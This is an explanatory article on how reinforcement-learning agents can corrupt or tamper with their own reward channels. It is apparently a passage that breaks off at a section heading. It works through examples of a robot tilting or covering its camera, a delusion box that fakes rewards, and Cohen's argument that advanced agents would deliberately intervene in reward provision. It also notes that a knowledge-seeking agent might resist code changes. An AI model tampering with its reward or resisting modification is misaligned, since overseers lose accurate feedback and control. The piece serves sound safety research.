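# When a learning agent's experiments change what its reward signal measures

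## How a reward signal is produced and what an experiment can do to it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a number, the reward, that goes up when things go well. The agent does not know at first what earns reward, so it has to experiment. Some of its experiments can alter the camera, the software or the person that produces the number. The agent then still receives a reward, but the reward no longer measures what the designer intended, and an agent that learns only from the reward may have no way to notice. Since the 2000s a small number of researchers, most of them theorists, have asked how this happens, when a capable agent would cause it deliberately, and what a designer can do about it.

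### The loop, and where the reward comes from

In the usual model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation o and a reward r, and the agent replies with an action a, which leaves the record o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ and so on. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, arrived at this model while looking for a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine. They needed a way to give an agent a goal without assuming that it understands language, so they settled on a signal that indicates only how good its present situation is. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as it can over time (often with later rewards counting for less). The designer can choose what causes the reward, much as a trainer can use the same treats to teach a dog different tricks.

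The two-part picture of agent and environment leaves out where the reward comes from. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, counts the computation of reward as part of the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. For a machine acting in the real world, that limit is only an assumption. Legg and Hutter pointed out that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the environment's state, and that a perfect agent with complete control over the environment would give itself the maximum reward forever. They thought the most accurate picture would have a third part, a goal system that interprets the environment and rewards the agent, but they treated it as part of the environment for convenience.

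That third part is physical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that even the score in a board game has to exist somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent able to act widely enough could reach it. Confining the agent to a simulation does not guarantee protection, because simulations can have bugs. One in Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right moves in the game.

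The reward channel is everything between the state of the world and the number the agent receives: sensors, people, programs and wires. The intended reward is what the designer wants the agent to earn, given the true state of the world, and the observed reward is the number that comes out at the agent's end. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, connect the two with a corruption function:

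observed reward in state s = C_s(intended reward in state s)

In an uncorrupted state, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In their example of a corrupted state, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C_s returns 1, the maximum, whatever the intended reward. Ordinary noise is a milder problem because readings that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low average out over repeated trials. A corrupt reading can be wrong in the same direction every time, so repeating the trial makes the agent more confident in the wrong value.

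Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built such a gap into a small simulated garden. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent steps on the square that holds a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head and sees every plant as watered, while the real plants go on drying. The researchers also kept a score hidden from the agent, based on the plants that really were watered, to represent the intended reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into the same garden, where GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41.

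### Why the agent has to interfere

An agent sees the reward only for the actions it takes. If it always repeats the best action it has found so far, it may never find a better one, but trying new actions means giving up reward it already knows how to get. When outcomes vary by chance, it has to try each action many times before the average is reliable. Exploration is taking actions that do not look best on present knowledge in order to learn. The simplest method is to act at random a small fraction of the time. A more capable agent can run experiments, which are actions or series of actions chosen partly for what it would learn from the results.

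Passive observation is easier than experiment but gives weaker evidence about causes. Suppose a cleaning robot sits on its charger and records that reward is high every morning, when the floor is clean and the sun is on it. Because the clean floor and the bright light always occur together, either could be the cause. The robot could separate them by switching on a lamp over a dirty floor at midnight. Such an intervention sets one thing independently of whatever normally determines it, so a change that follows is good evidence of what that thing causes. But the intervention also changes the world, and this can affect the reward channel.

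Researchers who work on safe exploration mostly study damage to things other than the reward channel. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The designer can attach a penalty to that mistake, and the robot, if it still works, learns not to repeat it. But when the robot damages the reward channel, it breaks the instrument that should record the mistake. If the damage happens to raise the reading, the learning algorithm treats the accident as a success.

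### What a sensor measures, and who decides

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, have a formula for what goes wrong in such a case. Leaving out the time index, it is

O = O(S; Θ)

S stands for the features of the world that matter to the task, such as which tiles on a floor are dirty. Θ describes the relation between those features and the observation O, including where the camera points, how clean its lens is, and what hangs in front of it. The reward function takes O and returns a number. A robot can therefore raise its reward either by changing S, as it does when it mops, or by changing Θ.

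Many changes to Θ are harmless. In the 2021 paper's example, an agent turns its head, which changes the relation between the room and the image in a way the designer expected. The paper also describes a simulated world in which the reward counts the diamonds in view, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. That also changes the relation, but in a way nobody planned for. When the agent pushes Θ outside its intended range, Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the reward function's input. This is what it means for an experiment to change what the reward measures, since O is now a reading of the pictures instead of the diamonds.

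Inspecting the hardware will not reveal the range. A camera with a photograph in front of it still works correctly and shows whatever is in front of it, so S has to mean the features relevant to the task, not the full state of the world. Leike and colleagues ask how the tomato agent is supposed to distinguish the bucket from an ingenious shortcut, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant automatically. Either would raise the observed reward to its maximum and keep it there. Only someone who knows that the goal was for the plants to be watered can tell them apart.

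Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, takes this further. Wireheading is the informal word for an agent taking over its own reward. In his example, an AI gets its reward if a human tester presses a button, and it tricks the tester into pressing it. If the builders wanted an honest assessment, the AI has wireheaded. If the tester is a meddlesome government inspector whom the builders want out of the way, the AI has done what they hoped. The software and the behaviour are the same in both cases. Armstrong concludes that wireheading is not a natural category, which seems right. The awkward consequence is that a designer who wants an agent to respect the intended range has to get at least some of the intention into the agent.

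Some cases are still borderline even then. Suppose a robot spends the day with its camera pointed at the one clean corner. If the designer allowed it to choose where to look, the robot is gaming a badly written reward, and the measuring relation is still within its range. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives a practical reason to distinguish gaming from tampering. A better reward function can in principle fix gaming, but tampering bypasses or alters the function, however well it is written. The paper lists the places where an agent might interfere: the feedback people give, the observation, the code of the reward function, and the machine register that holds the final number. Reward tampering covers interference with any of these, while input tampering is the narrower term for interfering with the reward function's input without changing the function.

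### Four ways an experiment can go wrong

Everitt and colleagues (2017) classify misspecified rewards, sensor errors, hijacked channels and misread instructions all as reward corruption. This grouping suits a theory of learning from bad data, but it hides differences that matter when deciding which experiments to allow.

An experiment may reveal a fault that was already there. The robot in the shower stepped under the water and discovered that water can short-circuit its sensor. Similarly, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have arrived without driving anywhere. The experiment does not change the map from states to rewards, which was already wrong in one part, and the reward still trains the agent as intended elsewhere. The harm depends on whether the agent returns to the faulty part, and a designer who reads the logs may welcome the discovery.

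An experiment can also create the fault. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models an action that modifies the reward sensor so that it always reports 1. If the modification lasts, the reported reward is wrong in every state, including those where it used to be right, until someone repairs the sensor.

When a person gives the reward, the experiment can change the person. Deceiving the judge is still close to input tampering, because she applies the same standards to a false picture. Changing what she wants is different, because the reward may then accurately reflect her wishes. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already do something similar by influencing users' emotions to generate more likes. Unlike a camera, a person has no factory setting to restore, and people also change their minds for good reasons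 after seeing what a machine can do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences and finds that each one either leans toward undesirable influence or is too averse to risk.

An experiment can also leave the sensor, the program and the judge unchanged and alter only what the agent believes its reward is about. Suppose a robot mops a tile and its reward goes up. That result is expected whether the reward is for clean tiles, for images of clean tiles, or for the number itself. According to *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, an idealized agent can never settle by observation which of these is right. It may decide that what satisfied the designers was sending the reward, and no observation could prove it wrong. An engineer who inspects the channel after such an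 experiment finds nothing to repair, but problems can begin later if the agent acts on its belief.

An experiment can also change the world while the reward signal still measures it accurately. For example, a robot might try a new detergent that lifts every stain. This changes S but not Θ, so O changes with S, and the reward changes with O. The reward can jump as suddenly and lastingly as it would with a broken sensor, and nobody could tell the two cases apart from the reward record alone. Distinguishing them requires another source of information, such as a second camera or a memory of which tiles the robot has not yet mopped.

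### A robot knocks its camera

Suppose a robot's reward at each step is the share of visible tiles that look clean. The room has 20 tiles, all visible to the robot's camera. Eight are dirty, so the observed reward is 12/20 = 0.6. The intended reward, the share of all 20 tiles that are clean, is also 0.6. Cleaning one tile raises both by 0.05. A learning algorithm learns only from these small changes in the observed reward. Mopping earns slightly more reward than idling, so the algorithm shifts the robot toward mopping.

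While exploring, the robot backs into a shelf and knocks the camera. This changes Θ but not S. The floor is the same, but the camera now covers only 12 tiles, all of them clean, so the observed reward is 12/12 = 1.0 while the intended reward is still 0.6.

| What the robot does next | Reward if the camera had stayed straight (equal to the intended reward) | Reward with the camera knocked |
|---|---|---|
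| Nothing | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Cleans one dirty tile | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Cleans all eight dirty tiles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spills dirt on a clean tile in view | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Pushes the camera back into place | 0.60 (already straight) | 0.60 |

With the camera knocked, idling and cleaning earn the same reward, so the robot can no longer learn to clean from the signal. The signal still carries a little information, since dirtying a tile in view lowers the reward by 0.08. Straightening the camera lowers it five times as much, from 1.0 to 0.6, so a robot that learns from reward alone will learn to leave the camera crooked. More experience does not help, because idling still earns the maximum every day.

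This robot had no plan and would have backed into the shelf even if the camera had been bolted down. A robot that knocks the camera on purpose does so because of the effect on its reward. Suppose it can clean one tile per step and looks 100 steps ahead. If it mops, its reward rises from 0.65 to 1.0 in increments of 0.05 over the first eight steps, which adds up to 6.6. It then collects 1.0 for each of the other 92 steps, for a total of 98.6. If it tilts the camera at the first step, it collects 100. The gain is only 1.4, the reward it would otherwise miss while the floor is still dirty, but an agent that maximizes observed reward will tilt the camera to get it. The gain is larger in a room where people keep tracking in mud.

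However, the robot has less motive to tilt that camera if it also steers by it, because it may need the information it would lose. Everitt and colleagues note this in a 2021 paper that works out such incentives with causal influence diagrams (graphs of decisions, chance events and utilities). If the reward function has a separate camera, the robot has no such reason to avoid tilting it.

The clumsy robot and the scheming one initially leave the same evidence, a tilted camera and a reading of 1.0. If the designer then fits a stronger bracket, the clumsy robot stops causing the fault, but the scheming one has reason to look for another method, such as hanging a photograph of clean tiles in front of the lens. A third robot might push the camera once to find out what happens. That push is deliberate, but the fault is a by-product. The clumsy robot's accident can also become a habit. If a caretaker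 straightens the camera every evening, and the learning algorithm credits whatever came just before the reading jumped from 0.6 to 1.0, the robot will learn to keep backing into the shelf, even though it has no model of its camera.

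## Agents that explore everything and agents that seek only knowledge

The robot in the last example knocked its camera by accident, and might never have done so. But if a designer requires an agent to end up doing as well as possible in whatever world it is in, the agent has to keep trying everything it can do, including actions that break its reward channel.

### Doing as well as possible in the end

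Theorists state this requirement in terms of value. The value of a policy (a rule that picks an action after every possible history) is the future reward it can expect from a given point on, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write V for the value of the agent's own policy and V* for the value of the best policy, one that already knows how the environment works. The agent is asymptotically optimal if

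V* − V → 0 as time goes on

in every environment of some large class. The class is usually all environments whose behaviour a computer program could calculate. It includes worlds that never restart, worlds whose rules change, and worlds with irreversible disasters in them.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) use two versions of the condition in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. The strong version requires the gap to shrink to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the average gap over the agent's life so far. Suppose one lever gives a reward two times in three and the other gives the same reward one time in three. A strongly optimal agent's chance of pulling the better lever must approach 1. A weakly optimal agent may keep having periods when it favors the worse lever, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks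 to zero. In both versions, V* is the best value still achievable from the agent's current position, so an agent stuck in a trap where every action is equally bad counts as optimal.

Simple random exploration is not enough. An agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t will explore infinitely often, but it can still miss an opportunity that appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its chances of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so on average it will explore at only one of them, even if it runs forever.

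Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, does better. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were true, and draws again. The true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps returning to it, and whenever it draws a false environment that predicts a better outcome, it tests the prediction. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that the expected gap goes to zero. They also showed that the method fails the strong condition. In their counterexample, a path may unlock at some unknown time, so the agent has to keep checking it forever and loses a fixed amount of reward with each check. They left open whether the method meets the weak condition, though Cohen and his co-authors list it as a method that does.

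BayesExp, another of these agents, estimates how much a stretch of exploration would shift its beliefs about which environment it is in, and explores whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold that falls over time. If its initial beliefs have finite entropy, it has only a finite amount to learn, so these stretches become rarer. BayesExp is weakly optimal.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, the first agent to meet the strong condition in all computable environments. Inq is designed for the case where an agent does not become more farsighted with age. It considers expeditions of every length m. At each step, it follows a given expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m+1)). The cap for a ten-step expedition is 1 in 1,100, and Inq draws again at every step,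 so it seldom completes a long one. But the chance stays above zero as long as Inq expects to learn something from the expedition.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a simpler agent that predicts its own future reward directly, without a model of the environment, and keeps choosing actions at random at a small fixed rate forever. If its hypotheses include the correct prediction and the rate is low enough, its gap eventually stays within any margin ε that the designer picks. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the paper's theorem allows one random choice in 10,000 steps. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent can achieve this for ε below 1/4.

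### The Try Everything lemma

All these agents explore without end, and Cohen and colleagues proved that any strongly optimal agent must. For any computable rule of behaviour, any number of steps m, and any recognizable kind of situation that keeps coming up, the agent will, with probability 1, follow that rule for m steps in a row from that situation infinitely many times. The same holds for weakly optimal agents if the situation takes up a lasting share of the agent's time. The proof assumes that nothing the agent can do in the true environment brings near-maximal value forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption.

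The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the cleaning robot has yanked its camera cable 40 times while sitting on its charger and never does so again. Consider a second world that is identical to the first until the 41st yank and pays a reward of 1 at every step after it. The robot's history fits both worlds equally well, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world, whenever the robot is back on its charger, the best policy is to yank the cable and collect the maximum reward forever. The robot's value stays below that maximum by some margin, because there is no heaven in the world it actually experiences. The gap between its value and the optimal value in the second world therefore never closes. But the second world is computable (its program is the first world's program plus a counter), so a strongly optimal agent has to close that gap. The robot must therefore yank the cable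 a 41st time, and by the same argument a 42nd.

The proof extends by induction to behaviour that takes m steps. If the agent carries out the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from the imagined heaven, and the argument applies to that last step.

The second world can be unlikely, as long as it is one of the worlds where the designer required the agent to succeed, and the designer required success in every computable world. In the comments on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post in which one of the paper's authors presented the result, a reader argued that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they can do well without exploring exhaustively. The author replied that people are only pretty sure of this, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent still has to give up some knowledge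 or risk destroying itself. Both are right. If the designer narrows the list of worlds, the agent can explore less, but the designer has to decide in advance which worlds to leave out, and the agent loses its guarantee of success if the real world is one of them.

### Whatever can happen, happens or moves out of reach

Cohen and colleagues prove that for a strongly optimal agent in a world without heaven, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. They call an event accessible infinitely often if a recognizable situation keeps recurring and a computable rule, followed for k steps from that situation, brings the event about with at least some fixed probability ε. By the lemma, the agent follows this rule infinitely often. Each separate attempt multiplies the chance that the event has not yet happened by at most 1 − ε. If ε is 1%, the chance that the event has not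 happened after 500 attempts is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

The event the authors had in mind is the agent's destruction. If that event becomes inaccessible, the agent has lost so much power that it can no longer even destroy itself, and they call it incapacitated. They also ran a simulation on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that gives a reward of −30 forever. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all explored until they fell into traps. The paper's own agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor (a trusted person or system that chooses actions in its place), avoided them.

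The theorem does not depend on the event being destruction, so it also applies to corruption of the reward channel. An asymptotically optimal agent will therefore either corrupt its reward channel or lose the ability to. The second outcome may be welcome, since a designer can bring it about by sealing the channel. But if each attempt at corruption has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the channel is not sealed against an agent with unlimited attempts. The theorem puts no limit on when the corruption happens, however, so it could come later than any real machine would last.

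Applying the theorem this way is difficult because the paper defines an event as a set of interaction histories, and a history contains only actions, observations and rewards. If a photograph over the lens produces exactly the images and rewards that a clean floor would, no event can distinguish the covered lens from the clean floor. The authors deal with the vagueness of "destroyed" by imagining a person who reads the history and answers yes or no. A person looking for corruption in the same history could detect it only if it left signs there.

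This gap is smaller than it looks because the history records the agent's actions. By the lemma, the robot will infinitely often make the movements meant to cover its lens. If those movements have at least a 1% chance of succeeding each time, whatever condition the hardware is in, the robot will eventually cover the lens, even though nobody could tell from the history. The theorem doesn't need this assumption about hidden hardware, but it is a mild one for a camera on a bracket.

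The other difficulty is the No Heaven assumption. Reward in the theorem means observed reward, so an agent that fixes its sensor to report 1 forever has reached heaven. Where such tampering is possible, the assumption fails and the proof no longer applies. The designer still has a problem, because while lasting tampering is within easy reach, V* is close to 1, and an asymptotically optimal agent has to bring its own value close to 1 too. If doing the intended task yields noticeably less reward, the agent must eventually tamper or lose the ability to do so. This follows directly from the definition of asymptotic optimality.

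An agent can also reach heaven by doing its task as intended. If the robot's floor stays clean once mopped, the robot receives a reward of 1.0 at every step, and an agent could in principle settle there and stop experimenting. According to Cohen and colleagues, none of the asymptotically optimal agents that existed when they wrote would stop, because Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not there is a heaven. Kim and Lee's later agent also keeps trying everything, because it chooses randomly and at any moment has a fixed chance of starting and finishing any given sequence of actions.

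### What the assumption of ergodicity hides

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids these results by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can then recover from every mistake, so trying everything does no lasting harm. An algorithm that relies on this assumption can fail catastrophically when a mistake is irreversible. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with algorithms that assume normally distributed noise, which often do only slightly worse when the noise has another distribution.

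The ergodicity assumption has a second problem when applied to the reward channel, because an agent that can undo a change may have no reason to. The robot with the crooked camera can straighten the camera at any time, so its room may well be ergodic, but the robot would lose reward by doing so.

A related condition in the Thompson sampling paper also depends on observed reward. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if an agent that has followed even the worst policy can switch to the best one and regain nearly all the value it would otherwise have had. They prove that in such environments, given some conditions on how the agent discounts future reward, Thompson sampling's regret (the total reward it gives up compared with the best policy) grows more slowly than time. Because value and regret are both sums of observed reward, a robot whose broken sensor reports 1.0 has nothing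 to recover from by this measure.

### An agent that may stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent assigns a prior probability to each environment and maximizes expected reward under that prior, which doesn't guarantee that it will do well in every environment. The best-known example is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues use a small example to show why such an agent may stop exploring.

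The agent has two actions. The safe one always pays 0.5. The risky one pays 0 before some unknown time i and 1 from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the risky action never paying and 1/4 to its paying from the very start, and it spreads the remaining 1/4 over later times. Rewards lose 10% of their weight per step. If the agent always plays safe, its value is 0.5. If it tries the risky action once at the start and returns to safety after a failure, its value is

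1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.25 + 0.3375 = 0.5875

so the trial is worthwhile. It pays because of the value of information, the expected gain in later reward from learning something before choosing.

Suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting time up to 100 and raises the probability that the risky action never gives a reward to 102/103. Even if one more trial led to the maximum reward forever in every case where the risky action eventually gives rewards, the trial's value would be at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. This is less than 0.5, so the agent takes the safe action from then on. If the risky action starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will never discover this and will keep getting half the reward it could.

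If the risky action is pushing the camera, a Bayes-optimal agent may leave the reward channel alone, whereas Cohen and colleagues' agents would not. But it does so only because its prior implies that another push isn't worth the risk, and with a different prior it would push again. Leike and colleagues cite an earlier result that a sufficiently bad prior can make a Bayesian agent follow almost any policy, however poor, as long as the policy yields some reward. In the discussion of the cat paper, its author gave this as the reason for not simply recommending Bayes-optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent strikes some balance between learning and safety, but nothing guarantees that the balance is right.

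### The delusion box

The agents discussed so far break the reward channel as a side effect of trying things. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what agents would do once they had learned that they could control their own inputs. They placed a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. At each step, the agent sends the box a small program, and the box applies it to the world's output before passing the result to the agent. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. They considered four agents that plan in the same way but maximize different things.

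| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching, as early as possible, a goal defined by its observations | Produces the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Replaces the world with a sequence it can predict |
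| Knowledge-seeking | How much it can rule out about what its environment might be | Does not use the box consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent does not need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, while refusing is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), a bound that assumes maximal reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly at lower values. For a robot that expects 0.6 from honest work, this threshold is 71%. The threshold can be much lower for the goal-seeking agent, which halves the worth of success with each step of delay. If it could fake success in three steps and honest work takes ten, a probability of 1/128 is enough.

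The knowledge-seeking agent gains when an observation rules out environments it had considered possible. The box outputs whatever the agent programmed it to output, so once the agent knows about the box, that output rules out nothing further. Using the box would also block observations from the outside world, where there is more to learn. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They present their claims as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems. An agent that avoids using the box constantly may still try it to see what it does.

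In a reply, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard suggested an alternative to pursuing knowledge, which is to define an agent's utility on its model of the environment instead of on its inputs. This requires an accurate model, but he argued that an agent without one could come to harm in simpler ways, such as by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Seeking knowledge for its own sake

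Orseau (2011) developed the knowledge-seeking agent further in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proving that it is strongly asymptotically optimal at its goal of exploring its world entirely, for certain ways of weighting the future. He explained the agent's appeal in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of advanced AI. An agent can fake a reward by manipulating its environment, but it cannot fake new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put there. A knowledge-seeking agent also doesn't need to balance exploring against earning reward, since its only goal is to explore.

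The 2011 agent worked only in worlds without chance. It sought observations that it could not predict, so it could mistake noise for information, and Orseau said that it might stare forever at a television tuned to no channel. That would be a delusion box of a kind, with static in place of a constant reward. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired this by having the agent maximize expected information gain, the quantity that BayesExp and Inq also use. If w(ν) is the probability the agent gives to environment ν before an observation and w′(ν) the probability after it, the gain is

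Σ w′(ν) log( w′(ν) / w(ν) )

summed over all environments ν. A robot that thinks it equally likely that its reward tracks clean floors or bright light gains one bit from a lamp experiment that settles the question. It gains nothing from tossing a coin it knows to be fair, although it cannot predict a single toss. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two kinds of agent coincide where the environment is deterministic.

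Orseau and his co-authors also show that the repaired agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where there would be nothing more to learn. BayesExp and Inq explore by the same measure yet fall into traps, partly because an agent can avoid only the traps it already suspects. Inq also ignores what it could learn after an expedition ends. A three-step expedition maximizes what Inq will know after three steps, so the last step may well lead into a trap if falling in is informative.

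The larger objection for a designer who needs a job done is that a knowledge-seeking agent has no task. Orseau (2014), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, considers this an advantage, because an ordinary agent depends on a "teacher" to set its rewards and so cannot be fully autonomous. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, also lists freedom from arbitrary reward signals as an advantage. But a robot that seeks only knowledge will stop mopping as soon as it has nothing left to learn from it. Without a reward, the designer has no way to tell the agent what to do, but adding one to get the floor cleaned also restores the agent's motive to tamper.

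A knowledge-seeking agent can still do harm even though it is indifferent to reward. Ring and Orseau describe it as interested in every part of its environment, especially the more complex parts, and the people and programs that produce rewards are among the most complex things near it. It has no reason to fake the rewards, but it has reason to find out how those people and programs respond to being deceived, frightened or taken apart, and nothing in its goal penalizes the damage. If its environment can rewrite its code, it also has reason to prevent that, because a modified agent might stop learning. It has reason to keep the camera it learns from working, but not to protect a sensor that it already understands and that only other people need.

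## Experiments that test what the reward is about

A knowledge-seeking agent would study its reward channel to learn about it, while an agent that wants reward would study it because it can collect more once it knows what the reward is for. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent of the second kind has an incentive to interfere with its own reward. The first four of the argument's six premises imply that a capable agent would deliberately experiment on the channel. Cohen went through all six in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

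### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Cohen starts by giving the designers a perfect measure of success, a magic box that displays how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The number, between 0 and 1, is always correct, so the designers haven't chosen the wrong goal. But Cohen has seen no convincing way to turn the words "make the world better" into a program that chooses its actions accordingly, so the designers still have to get the number to the agent. They point a camera at the box, run a character-recognition program on the picture, and send the result to the agent as its reward.

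After a while the agent has a long record of actions and rewards, and two models fit all of it. In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, while in the proximal model it is the number the camera records. Cohen took the terms from the problem of distal content, a puzzle in philosophy about why a thought is about, for example, a distant cow rather than the light from the cow that reaches the eye. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are equal, so both models predict every reward correctly.

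The agent can quickly distinguish the two models by holding up a sheet of paper with a different number on it. Suppose the box shows 0.4 throughout, and add a third model, in which the reward is the number sent down the wire behind the camera.

| What the agent does | Box model predicts | Camera model predicts | Wire model predicts | Reward that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
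| Holds a paper reading 0.9 in front of the lens | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Removes the paper and feeds 1.0 into the wire | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The experiment refutes the distal model only as a forecast of the reward the agent will receive. The box still shows what the designers care about. Cohen remarks that if the agent never interrupted the channel, both models would be equally correct, so the experiment partly creates the difference it detects.

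The camera model also fails when the agent reaches the wire. The reward always follows the link nearest the agent, so any experiment that separates two links will support the model based on the nearer one. In the last model in the series, the reward is the number that arrives. No observation can refute that model, because the agent never observes a reward that failed to arrive. Even if the designers catch the agent with the paper and send it a reward of 0 as a reprimand, the 0 fits the model because it is also a number that arrives.

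As with the bucket in the tomato garden, calling the 0.9 a false reading requires already knowing the goal. This agent knows its goal only through the reward, so it can't make that judgment.

### An agent that asks where its reward comes from

Cohen's first premise is that an advanced agent will hypothesize about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. He imagines an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. If it learned only by slow trial and error, it would use up its attempts before making much progress. A good player uses the first few attempts to guess what the game rewards and test those guesses, then uses the rest to score. Some difficult and valuable jobs also require the worker to find out along the way what counts as doing well.

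One objection is that nobody has to build this reasoning into an agent. A developer could mutate programs at random and keep the ones that collect the most reward. Cohen replies that this search would find a program that does the reasoning itself, because programs that don't would collect less reward. His reply is convincing for work whose demands keep changing, but he accepts that a program could do a narrow, repetitive job well without explicitly reasoning about what it is supposed to achieve. The premise therefore covers general-purpose agents and leaves out much of the automation now in use.

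The second premise is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If it considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than another and cares only about its next five rewards, it would be foolish to spend any of those five steps on a test. It should test if the two hypotheses are about equally plausible, the test takes few steps, and the agent will be working for years.

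The interviewers on Hear This Idea wondered whether this needed to be a separate premise, since any successful agent would seem to plan this way. Cohen thinks it does, because he has designed a theoretical agent that violates it by assuming the worst about anything unfamiliar. But he had to construct that agent on purpose, and he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the premise. The premise doesn't specify what the agent counts as a benefit when it weighs the benefits and downsides of learning, and Cohen's critics focus on this.

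### Why a chess program would not bother

The third premise is that the agent does not begin with an overwhelming bias against the proximal model. The agent only has to consider that model plausible enough to be worth checking, and need not favour it.

A program that has only ever played chess would probably not test what its reward is about. Its distal model, that it gets reward when it wins, requires only a board and some rules. For the proximal model, it would have to suppose that a computer on some planet simulates the chess game and records the winner in a memory cell. Nothing else in its experience requires these assumptions. An agent that prefers simpler explanations would give the proximal model so little probability that it would never use a move to test it. It would also have trouble designing the experiment, because it would have to communicate with the people watching through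 its chess moves.

The difference is much smaller for an agent that works in the world outside a game. It already needs a detailed model of people, computers and cameras to do its job, so the hypothesis that its reward comes from what a camera records takes only a little more description. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior probability. If the proximal model needs 1,000 more bits than the distal one, as it might for the chess program, testing it would not be worthwhile in any realistic lifetime. If the proximal model needs only ten more bits, its prior probability is about one in a thousand.

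Developers could try to keep even very capable agents in the chess program's position by giving them only artificial problems whose solutions happen to be useful. DeepMind did this with AlphaTensor, which played a kind of game to search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Cohen answers that somebody first has to notice which artificial problems are worth solving, and a very advanced agent would be better at that than its owners. The owners would therefore have little reason to keep it out of the real world. Many agents now also start from language models, which have been trained on text about computers, cameras and reward before they receive their first training reward, and this makes the chess program even less typical.

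Cohen also argues that an agent which rules out the proximal model without evidence would have to be dogmatic, and that a dogmatic agent would make mistakes elsewhere. This argument is weaker, because an agent could have one narrow prejudice and remain open-minded about everything else. But it is hard to know how to give an agent that prejudice.

### What one test is worth

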